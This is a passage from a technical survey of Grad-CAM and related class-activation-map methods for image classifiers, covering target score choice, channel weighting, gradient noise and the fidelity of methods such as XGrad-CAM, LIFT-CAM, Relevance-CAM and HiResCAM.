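The target score is $z_c - \beta$. The paper motivates this partly with a mistaken claim that a logit's gradient equals the negative sum of its rivals' gradients because softmax outputs sum to one. This relation holds for probabilities, not logits. In the boxer example, the face has a gradient of 2 for "boxer", and its gradients for the rivals also sum to 2, not −2. The method does not depend on this claim.

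The gradient of the log-sum-exp (LSE) version, $\beta_{\text{LSE}}$, is the average of the rivals' gradients weighted by $q_i$, so the gradient of $z_c - \beta_{\text{LSE}}$ is the softmax bracket. Apart from a constant, this target score is the log-odds of the class, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. It gives the same rescaled map as the probability, but its gradient lacks the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ and so does not vanish with it, provided the software computes the score from the logits.

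The following table applies each target score to the boxer example. The last column shows whether adding the same image-dependent quantity to every logit can change the map.

| Target score | Channel 1 (face) | Channel 2 (markings) | Affected by a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.171 | No |
| Log-probability | 0.02 | 0.19 | No |
| ReST | 2.02 | 1.19 | Yes |
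| Finer-CAM, both rivals, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes, 40% of it remains |
| Logit minus mean of rivals | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Logit minus highest rival | 0 | 2 | No |
| Logit minus LSE of rivals | 0.2 | 1.9 | No |

### How much the choice changes real maps

Piland and colleagues compared LSE maps with Grad-CAM maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, scaling every map from 0 to 1. Because the LSE version reproduces the probability map, their results indirectly show how far probability and logit maps differ. The mean squared difference was 0.062 on DenseNet-121, 0.066 on ResNet-50, 0.085 on Inception-v3 and 0.006 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A value of 0.066 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.26 per pixel, which would be clearly visible. The values varied widely between photographs, so single examples are a poor guide, including those in Lerma and Lucas and the ELI5 tutorial that showed little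 change.

Subtracting the mean of the rivals, by contrast, changed the maps by less than 0.001 on all four networks. Up to a constant factor, $z_c - \beta_{\text{mean}}$ is the logit minus the average of all logits. Subtracting that average removes any quantity shared by all classes, so the tiny change implies that these networks had almost no shared part, which fits the argument about training. The logit-shift argument is valid, but it seems to have little practical effect for ordinary ImageNet networks.

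The two results also suggest that the logit and probability maps can differ a great deal when one similar class holds most of the leftover probability, as "bull mastiff" does in the example. When that probability is spread thinly over many unrelated classes, the rivals' weighted average is close to their plain average, which is near zero, so the two maps almost agree. The small difference on ConvNeXt-Tiny may mean that this network spreads its leftover probability more evenly.

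Subtracting the mean matters more when someone has tampered with the network. Piland and colleagues trained each network for one more pass through the data with an extra objective that pushed its heatmaps towards the edges of the image. Compared with standard Grad-CAM, subtracting the mean reduced the mean squared change in the heatmaps from 0.102 to 0.046 on DenseNet-121, from 0.232 to 0.057 on ResNet-50 and from 0.255 to 0.040 on Inception-v3. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, it increased the change slightly, from 0.111 to 0.115.

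This is likely because the extra training put much of the false pattern into the part of the gradient shared by all classes, where it doesn't reduce accuracy. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, because the extra training may also have changed what the networks use, and a correct map should then change too. Piland and colleagues left out insertion and deletion tests because they consider them unsuitable for manipulated networks.

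### A separate sigmoid head

Oh and Noh avoid softmax by training a second head to supply the channel weights. This head is a copy of the classifier's head with fresh weights and a sigmoid output for each class, so it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each one. Only the new head is trained, and the original still makes the classifier's prediction. Each sigmoid output depends on its logit's value relative to zero, so adding the same quantity to every logit changes the outputs, unlike with softmax. Training therefore constrains that shift. The method also sets negative channel weights to zero before forming the map.

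Its localisation results on ImageNet are mixed. The figures give the percentage of images with both the right class and a correct box.

| Network | Grad-CAM | With sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 37.04% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.14% | 40.34% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.57% | 33.72% |

A further test kept the negative weights, to separate the effect of the new head from that of dropping them. The figure was then 43.24% on VGG-16 and 41.11% on ResNet-50. Most of the gain on VGG-16 came from the new head, but on ResNet-50 the new head alone made almost no difference. If softmax routinely distorted logit maps, ResNet-50 should have benefited as well. VGG-16's copied head has newly trained hidden layers, which may explain its gain better than the removal of softmax does.

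Average Drop improved much more, falling on Stanford Cars from 56.10% to 9.96% for VGG-16 and from 29.53% to 3.66% for ResNet-50. The new head may account for only part of this improvement, because ordinary Grad-CAM kept its negative weights in this comparison, and dropping negative weights can make a map cover more of the image. The results also depend on how the new head is trained. Each image belongs to one class out of 1,000, and when Oh and Noh did not give the positive cases extra weight, localisation on VGG-16 fell to 9.28%.

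A more basic objection, which also applied to CAM on a modified VGG-16, is that the map explains a head that did not make the prediction. The new head may locate a class's features well, but it cannot show why the softmax head preferred one class to another.

### A test with planted triggers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared gradients from logits and probabilities on networks trained with a backdoor. They added a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained network then assigned the false class whenever the trigger was present, so a good map for that class should mark the trigger. They replaced the map's highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean image and checked how often the network still assigned the false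 class. They also measured how much of the trigger the map marked.

Grad-CAM and FullGrad, grouped as CAM-based methods, tended to do better with probabilities than with logits. The gap narrowed as the number of classes grew from ten in CIFAR-10 to 1,000 in ImageNet. Methods that accumulate gradients along a path of images did better with logits, so probabilities are not better for every method.

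The task probably favours maps that compare classes. The photograph still contains the original object, which supports the true class, while the trigger shifts the decision towards the false one. A probability map subtracts the evidence for the true class, which should help to isolate the trigger. The benchmark is good evidence that probabilities help to explain why a network chose one class over another, but it does not test how well a map finds all the evidence for a class.

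### What common software does

The original Grad-CAM and the Keras example use logits. Two PyTorch libraries, pytorch-grad-cam and the more general explanation library Captum, differentiate the chosen class's entry in whatever output the user's model returns. Standard PyTorch image classifiers return logits, so both libraries use logits with those models by default. If the user's model ends in a softmax, the same code computes the maps from probabilities without warning. Other programs are written to use probabilities, including a 2021 TensorFlow implementation by I. Uddin that Lerma and Lucas cite.

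Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" can therefore show different things about the same prediction, and readers cannot tell which unless the caption names the target score. The logit is the natural choice for showing the evidence for a class. A difference of logits or the log-odds can be used to compare similar classes without the rounding problems of the probability.

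## Why can a channel with a larger weight contribute less?

A channel's weight is the change in the class score per unit of activation, but its contribution also depends on how active it is. Even if every gradient is exact, a weakly active channel with a large weight can contribute less than a strongly active one with a small weight. Wang and colleagues noticed such a mismatch, named it "false confidence" and used it as an argument for Score-CAM, which replaces the gradients. The name is misleading because the mismatch has nothing to do with an overconfident model.

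### The example behind the term

Wang and colleagues start from the premise that if one channel has at least as large a weight as another, the image region that activates the first should be at least as important to the class as the region that activates the second. To check this, they pick channels at random, enlarge each to the size of the image, and multiply the image by it, so that only the region where the channel was active stays visible. They then record how far the target score rises above its value for an image of zeros.

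Wang and colleagues give an example with three channels, whose weights are 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The channel with the largest weight marks the head, but it raises the score least. They suggest that vanishing gradients and the averaging of gradients may be responsible, but they test neither explanation.

This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. The paper describes counterexamples as easy to find, but doesn't report how many channels or images the search covered. A layer with 512 channels has about 131,000 pairs of channels, so a few reversed pairs would be easy to find even if the weights ordered nearly all pairs correctly.

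It is also unclear whether the example uses the logit or the probability as the score. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit. Wang and colleagues define Grad-CAM with the gradient of the probability, although the score is labeled a logit in a comment in their Score-CAM algorithm. *Shap-CAM* (2022) repeats the probability definition. A channel that supports two dog breeds equally can have a large logit weight but hardly raise the probability of either. If the weights came from one score and the measured rises from the other, that alone could explain why the channel with the larger weight contributes less.

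Later papers have used the term "false confidence" more loosely. *CF-CAM* attributes it to noise and local gradient spikes, and then refers to "noise-driven overconfidence". Noise may well produce misleading weights, but a channel with a larger weight can contribute less even without noise.

### Slope and contribution

When the head is a GAP layer followed by one linear layer, a channel contributes its classifier weight times its mean activation, $w_k^c \bar{A}^k$, to the logit. Wang and colleagues do not give the mean activations in their example, so the values below are invented.

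| Channel | Weight | Mean activation | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.0135 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 1.0 | 0.021 |

The order by contribution is the reverse of the order by weight, although the gradients are constant and exact.

The reversal doesn't make the Grad-CAM map wrong, because the map multiplies each weight by the activations. On this head, the cells of a weighted channel add up to its contribution, so channel 3 correctly supplies three times as much of the map as channel 1. In their premise, Wang and colleagues compare only the weights and leave out the activations.

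The brightest spot can still come from channel 1. Suppose the grid has four cells, and channel 1 has a value of 0.8 in one cell and 0 in the rest, while channel 3 has a value of 1 in all four. Channel 1 then adds 0.007 to that one cell, and channel 3 adds about 0.005 to every cell. This is correct too, because the evidence from channel 1 is smaller in total but concentrated in one place.

More generally, the order of the weights means little because it depends on how each channel is scaled. In VGG-16, one could multiply a filter and its bias by ten and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by ten. ReLU and max pooling both carry a positive factor through unchanged, so every prediction would stay the same. The channel's activations would be ten times larger and its Grad-CAM weight ten times smaller, so the map would also stay the same. Rescaling channels this way could put the positive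 weights in any order without changing any prediction or heatmap.

### What the masking test measures

Before using a channel as a mask, Wang and colleagues rescale it so that its values run from 0 to 1:

$$s(A^k) = \frac{A^k - \min A^k}{\max A^k - \min A^k}$$

This step discards the channel's strength. A channel that peaks at 0.1 and one that peaks at 10 give the same mask if their patterns match. If the three channels in the table had the same pattern, the test would give all three the same rise, although their contributions differ by a factor of three.

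The test also measures the effect of an image region rather than of a single channel. The network recomputes all its channels from the masked image, so the new score depends on everything the visible pixels activate. Two channels that are active in the same place get the same result even if one supports the class and the other counts against it. *Poly-CAM* (2022) describes the quantity more carefully, as an estimate of how the channel's "spatial support" contributes to the softmax output.

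*Poly-CAM* adds the opposite test, which hides the region and records how far the score falls. The two can disagree when the head needs several pieces of evidence at once. Take the logit

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. The logit is 1 and both slopes are 1. Either channel alone gives a logit of 0, so showing one at a time suggests that neither matters. Removing either one also brings the logit down to 0, which suggests that each accounts for all of it. A head that raises the score only slightly when shown alone may therefore still be essential to recognising the whole animal.

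An image with everything darkened except one soft-edged patch also looks like nothing in the training data, an objection that *SVD-Fusion CAM* raises to perturbation tests in general. The small rise for the head could partly reflect how the network handles strange images. The published example compares the slope for a channel with the effect of showing a region by itself, and there is no reason why the two should rank the channels in the same order.

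### XGrad-CAM

A better comparison sets a channel to zero inside the network and leaves the others alone. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, turned this comparison into a requirement for the weights. Their sensitivity axiom states that the drop in the logit after removing a channel should equal that channel's total in the map before the final ReLU:

$$z_c(A) - z_c(A \setminus A^k) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

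Their conservation axiom states that the whole map should add up to the logit:

$$z_c(A) = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

If the head is nonlinear, there may be no set of weights that satisfies both sensitivity and conservation. In the earlier example of two channels with the same evidence, removing either one leaves the logit at 1, so sensitivity requires each channel's total to be 0, but conservation requires the totals to add up to 1. Fu and colleagues therefore look for weights that come close to satisfying both axioms.

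Their method, XGrad-CAM, replaces the plain average of the gradients with an average weighted by the activations:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{m,n} A^k_{mn}} \, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Suppose a channel has activations of 3 and 1 in two cells, with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.3, so the channel's total in the map is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. XGrad-CAM weights each gradient by its activation in the average, which gives (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1)/4 = 0.4 and a total of 1.6. This total is the sum of gradient times activation over the cells, which is the linear estimate of the channel's contribution. With XGrad-CAM, gradients in cells where the channel is inactive don't affect its weight.

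With a GAP layer and one linear layer, all the gradients in a channel are equal, so every weighted average of them is the same number. Fu and colleagues prove in an appendix that XGrad-CAM then reduces to Grad-CAM and CAM.

The derivation relies on the fact that, in a ReLU network, the logit equals the sum of gradient times activation over all cells and channels, plus terms from the additive constants (biases) in the head. XGrad-CAM corrects the averaging but not saturation, because it ignores the bias terms, which can be the whole score in a saturated head. For $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a)$ at $a = 2$, the gradient is 0 and the logit of 1 comes entirely from the biases, so XGrad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0, just as Grad-CAM does.

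XGrad-CAM is also unstable when activations can be negative, because it divides by their sum. With activations of 2 and −1.9 and gradients of 1 and 0.9, the plain average of the gradients is 0.95. The weighted average is 0.29/0.1 = 2.9, more than either gradient, because the activations nearly cancel in the denominator. In Cai's ImageNet tests, XGrad-CAM had a slightly better Average Drop than Grad-CAM on VGG-16 (20.42% against 22.67%), where the target layer came after the ReLU. It was far worse on ResNet-50 (40.03% against 16.91%), probably because the target layer was the output of the last convolution, before normalisation and ReLU, so its activations could be negative. The other ResNets Cai tested show the same pattern.

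Some descriptions of XGrad-CAM leave out the division by the sum of the channel's activations. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) gives the weight as the sum of the element-wise product of activations and gradients. That sum is the channel's contribution rather than a slope, so a map that multiplies it by the activations counts the activations twice.

### LIFT-CAM

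LIFT-CAM uses contributions as weights on purpose. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat each channel as a feature that is either present or absent, and approximate the head by a sum:

$$g(a') = \alpha_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k a'_k$$

Here $a'_k$ is 1 if channel $k$ keeps its activations and 0 if they are set to zero. The weight $\alpha_k$ is chosen to be the channel's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the logit over all the orders in which the channels could be added. The players are channels here, rather than grid positions as in Cai's work. Computing the Shapley values exactly for 512 channels is infeasible, so LIFT-CAM estimates them with DeepLIFT, using zero as the reference activation. One backward pass gives a contribution for every cell, and a channel's weight is the sum over its cells. The weights add up to the difference between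 the logit for the actual activations and the logit with all channels at zero.

DeepLIFT and Shapley values handle the earlier example of two channels with the same evidence, where gradients and single removals give neither channel any credit. Both methods give each channel 0.5. The Shapley value is 0.5 because whichever channel comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0.

LIFT-CAM then multiplies these contributions by the activations to form the map, which counts the activations twice because the contributions already include them. On a head with a GAP layer and one linear layer, a channel's total in the map is therefore proportional to $w_k^c (\bar{A}^k)^2$. In the table of three channels, channel 3 contributes three times as much as channel 1 but gets fifteen times as much of the LIFT-CAM map. The map also changes under the rescaling described above. If a channel's activations are made ten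 times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, its contribution stays the same but its part of the map becomes ten times brighter. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM do not have this defect.

LIFT-CAM nevertheless scores well. On 1,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Jung and Oh report an Average Drop of 29.15%, compared with 31.89% for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC, LIFT-CAM's is 17.15% and Grad-CAM's is 30.73%. LIFT-CAM also did better in all ten further draws of 1,000 ImageNet images. Jung and Oh acknowledge that Average Drop favours maps with large values. Cai shows that, in an extreme case, a map that is uniform except for one pixel gets an almost perfect score. LIFT-CAM's lead is smaller on insertion (0.471 against 0.443) and deletion (0.087 against 0.089), which depend only on the order of the pixels.

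The results for ResNet-50 cast doubt on whether the higher scores come from describing the network more accurately. On this network, Grad-CAM's map already divides the logit exactly among the cells, apart from the bias, while LIFT-CAM counts the activations twice. Yet LIFT-CAM had the better (lower) Average Drop on ImageNet, 13.21% against Grad-CAM's 15.80%. The same table in Jung and Oh's supplement lists 13.36% for XGrad-CAM, which should match Grad-CAM exactly on a linear head like ResNet-50's. The unexplained 2.44-point difference between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM is almost as large as LIFT-CAM's 2.59-point advantage over Grad-CAM.

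### Do the weights misrank channels?

Showing that Grad-CAM misranks channels requires comparing quantities of the same kind. As with partial saturation, these are a channel's total in the Grad-CAM map and the drop in the logit when the channel is set to zero, alone or in a group. The test would count, over many images, how often the two measures rank a pair of channels in opposite orders, and record by how much. On a network with a GAP layer and one linear layer, the two measures must agree, so any disagreement would point to an error in the code.

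Jung and Oh ran the best-known later test, but it does not quite meet this standard. On VGG-16, they estimated every channel's Shapley value from 10,000 random orders. They then compared each method's weights with these values using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional, and averaged the results over 500 images from each dataset.

| Method | ImageNet | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
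|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Score-CAM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's 0.49 on ImageNet is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the test compares gradient weights, which are slopes, with contributions. Even in the table of three channels, where Grad-CAM accounts for the logit perfectly, the cosine similarity between weights and contributions is only 0.83. The test would have been fair if each gradient weight had first been multiplied by the channel's summed activation, but Jung and Oh do not report that version.

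Score-CAM's result casts more doubt on the original complaint. Its weights come from the masking test, which is supposed to reveal what each channel contributes, yet they match the estimated contributions worst of all. This may be partly because Score-CAM normalises its weights to be positive, whereas contributions can be negative. But the match would also be poor if masking measures regions rather than channels.

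Ablation-CAM's high values suggest that shared evidence is a minor problem for single channels of VGG-16 on ImageNet. If many channels duplicated one another, removing them one at a time would understate their Shapley values unevenly, and the similarity would be well below 0.97. Jung and Oh's supplement also supports this. Two estimates of the contributions, each from a single random order, had an average similarity of 0.876 on ImageNet, so a channel's effect depended little on which others were already present. On PASCAL VOC the average was only 0.384, so the ImageNet result does not apply to every VGG-16. A few very strong channels could also dominate these similarities and hide errors in the rest.

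XGrad-CAM addresses only one of the two causes that Wang and colleagues proposed, the averaging, because it uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM. In Jung and Oh's tests on VGG-16, the two methods scored almost the same: XGrad-CAM scored 0.446 on insertion and 0.088 on deletion, and Grad-CAM scored 0.443 and 0.089. Averaging the gradients without regard to where a channel is active therefore seems to do little harm to the pixel ranking on this network, although these scores don't measure how often two channels swap ranks.

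## What do noise and averaging do to the weights?

Grad-CAM weights each channel by an average of gradients, which can differ from cell to cell and change abruptly between similar images. Averaging dampens the abrupt changes, but it also removes information about where in the channel an activation raised the score and where it lowered it. The map can then highlight places that counted against the class or that the network could not use. These two problems, like saturation, do not affect the logit's gradient if only a GAP layer and one linear layer follow the target layer.

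### Why gradients jump

A small change in the image can push a ReLU across its threshold, and the gradient then switches on or off although the unit's output has barely moved. Depth multiplies the effect. Take a layer that computes

$$f(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Three such layers in a row turn an input of 0.12 into 0.24, 0.48 and finally 0.96. They turn 0.13 into 0.26, 0.52 and also 0.96. The outputs are the same, but the slope is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 at the first input and 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8 at the second. Unlike in saturation, the gradient is large, but it describes the function accurately only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input.

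In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how the gradient changes with the input in untrained networks. They fed 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2 into networks with 200 ReLUs per hidden layer and plotted the gradient at each number. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

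They also derived how fast the resemblance disappears. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output, and a path counts only if every ReLU on it is active. Suppose each of the $L$ layers in between has $N$ units, half of them active for any one input and a quarter active for both of two inputs. About $(N/2)^L$ paths are then active for each input, but only $(N/4)^L$ for both. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared ones make the two gradients alike, and the correlation is

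$$\frac{(N/4)^L}{(N/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

For ten layers this is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a ResNet, slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$, or about 0.06 for ten layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, slows it further to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$, or about 0.3. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same difference between plain and residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

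This analysis has limited implications for Grad-CAM because it covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. The formula also assumes that two inputs share no more active units than chance would produce, which fits two unrelated photographs better than two nearly identical ones. Gradients for a cat and a teapot ought to differ, so a low correlation between them isn't noise. The experiment with evenly spaced numbers is a closer test of whether gradients are noisy across similar inputs, but it uses a toy network that takes a single number as input.

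$L$ counts only the layers after the target layer. In VGG-16, two hidden ReLU layers follow the last convolutional layer and eight follow the third pooling layer, so the formula gives correlations of 1/4 and 1/256 respectively. Gradient noise should therefore be a problem mainly for earlier target layers.

### Earlier layers and Relevance-CAM

Earlier layers are attractive because their grids are finer. According to *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023), they hold more detailed information about objects, but with more noise. Grad-CAM's maps get worse at these layers, as Selvaraju and colleagues saw with an image of a tiger cat. This might be because the channels respond only to edges and textures, so that no weighting could pick out the cat, or because the weights are bad.

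Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, separated these explanations by keeping the channels and replacing the gradients. Their weights come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it backwards in shares. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its positive input:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{m} x_{m} w_{mj}^+}\,R_j$$

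Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight if positive and zero otherwise. If two units supply 3 and 1 of the positive input to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. A unit just above its threshold has an activation near zero and so receives almost no relevance, whereas a gradient passes through it unchanged. Switching such a unit off therefore has little effect on the relevance. To make the result class-specific, Lee and colleagues start with the target class's logit and divide the negative of that logit equally among the other classes. A channel's weight is the sum of the relevance over its cells.

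The maps were tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping the half of the pixels with the highest map values and measuring Average Drop, where lower is better.

| Network and target layer | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second of four stages | 74.91 | 56.59 | 39.02 |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 23.13 | 21.89 | 21.53 |
| VGG-16, third pooling layer | 85.43 | 76.11 | 72.25 |
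| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 23.15 | 21.22 | 22.42 |

The three methods perform similarly at the last layer but very differently at earlier ones. Localisation on ResNet-50 shows the same pattern. After the first stage, the overlap with the object's box was 0.12 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 for Relevance-CAM, and after the last stage it was 0.34 for both. Since all the methods combine the same channels, the early layers evidently contain usable information that Grad-CAM's weights miss. Score-CAM also recovers some of it, but Lee and colleagues report that it is usually more than 500 times slower than Relevance-CAM.

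It is less certain that shattering is the reason. By the formulas of Balduzzi and colleagues, gradients should shatter more in VGG-16, which has no skip connections, than in ResNet-50. But Relevance-CAM beats Grad-CAM at the earlier layer by 36 points on ResNet-50 and only 13 on VGG-16. Lee and colleagues suggest that VGG-16's middle channels carry less information about the class, which would limit any weighting method. Their more direct evidence comes from one photograph of a tench, for which the gradient weights in ResNet-50's third stage were flat and irregular while a few channels dominated the relevance weights. They did not measure whether the gradient weights change between nearly identical photographs, as they would if they were noise in Balduzzi and colleagues' sense.

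Relevance also differs from a gradient in two ways besides noise. It already estimates contribution, so multiplying it by the activations, as LIFT-CAM does, counts the activations twice, and the rule ignores negative weights. Either difference could affect the scores. Lee and colleagues attribute the noise partly to saturated activation functions, but Balduzzi and colleagues treat shattering as separate from vanishing gradients. The tent-shaped example above has no flat region between 0 and 1.

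### Variation within a channel

Gradients can also vary between the cells of one channel. In *Ablation-CAM*, Desai and Ramaswamy observed that the gradients of channel 437 in VGG-16 had no spatial relation to the channel's activations, unlike in networks without fully connected layers. They took this as a reason to distrust gradient weights.

One channel is a small sample, and the mismatch may not be noise. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, so an activation at the top of the grid can affect the score differently from one at the bottom. A large gradient where the channel is inactive means only that the score would rise if the channel became active there. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells, so gradients from cells where the channel is inactive help set the weight for cells where it is active.

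### What the average removes

Suppose a channel is active only in the left column of a 2 by 2 grid, and its gradients have opposite signs in the two columns:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 2 in both left cells, so the channel contributes 4 to the logit by the linear estimate. But the channel disappears from the Grad-CAM map because its average gradient is 0. The positive gradients are cancelled by negative ones from cells where the channel's activation is zero. The result looks like saturation, although no individual gradient is zero.

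A second example puts heat in the wrong place:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 2/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both top cells the value 1.5. The products of gradient and activation are 12 at the top left and −6 at the top right, so the top right cell lowered the score, but the map shows both cells as equally bright. XGrad-CAM weights the gradients by the activations, which gives a channel weight of 1 and a value of 3 in both cells. The total is now 6, which equals the sum of the products, but the top right cell is still bright because a single weight per channel can't give two equal activations opposite signs.

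Averaging the gradients reduces noise. If their errors were independent, averaging over a grid of 196 cells would reduce the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{196} = 14$. The real reduction is probably smaller, because one ReLU in the head affects the gradients of many cells.

Cai argues for averaging because noise or vanishing gradients may make the gradients inaccurate, while the activations are more dependable since they keep the spatial structure of the image. It may then be better to take the layout from the activations and only one number per channel from the gradients. Cai calls this the "content reserved" property and acknowledges that it may sacrifice an accurate division of the score among positions. The argument depends on how noisy the gradients are. If they differ between cells because the head treats positions differently, averaging removes signal. The earlier test in which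 Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average with the maximum doesn't settle this, because both versions give one weight per channel.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the second example, the result after the ReLU is 12 at the top left and 0 at the top right. When the head is linear, the value at each position before the ReLU equals the Shapley value that Cai derives for that position.

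Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then

$$z_c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

with a separate weight for each cell of each channel. The gradient at a cell is its weight, so the HiResCAM map before the ReLU divides the logit, apart from the constant $b_c$, exactly among the cells. Every positive cell raised the score by the amount shown. Grad-CAM replaces the weights within a channel by their average, so its map has no such guarantee.

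HiResCAM's guarantee sets it apart from Grad-CAM only in networks that end in one fully connected layer with no GAP layer before it. If there is a GAP layer before the linear layer, as in ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM and CAM. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee. HiResCAM is then a linear estimate and fails under saturation as Grad-CAM does, because a gradient of zero makes its product with the activation zero. To get maps that differ, Draelos and Carin had to change the final layers of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121.

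They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012 and measured the distance between each map and the exact division of the logit. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, as the proof implies. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. Averaging therefore altered the maps, but it is hard to tell how much these distances matter without a reference for what counts as large.

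Grad-CAM nevertheless outlined objects better than HiResCAM. With the best threshold for each class, its overlap with the annotated outlines on the ResNet was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%. Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps and collected five answers to each of three questions. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called Grad-CAM's map larger and 14% called HiResCAM's larger. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

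The workers often preferred Grad-CAM's less accurate map, even though HiResCAM is exact on these networks. Grad-CAM spreads a channel's weight over everything the channel responds to, which tends to fill out the object even if the network used only part of it. Draelos and Carin therefore recommend Grad-CAM for segmentation but not for explanation. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor relying on Grad-CAM would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the network had learned, though a few chosen scans cannot show how often this happens.

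### Heat where the network cannot look

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested Grad-CAM on networks that cannot use part of the image. The saliency map should be blank in that part, so the test needs no annotations or altered images.

Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and draw all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at any cell satisfies

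$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m_{ij} \rVert$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of cells before and after pooling, and $\lVert m_{ij} \rVert$ is the overall brightness of the image patch beneath the cell. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black. This includes the lower half, because the channel weights depend only on the upper half but Grad-CAM applies them to the whole channel.

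The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM suppresses the unused half of the grid, but not that Grad-CAM reliably highlights it. The random channel weights are centred on zero, so before the final ReLU a cell's value is equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average over many random networks positive, but a given cell is still blank in about half of those networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only untrained networks and a single linear layer. They defend the second restriction by pointing out that most networks since ResNet end in one linear layer. But in a ResNet a GAP layer comes before that linear layer, so no one could switch off half of the grid in this way.

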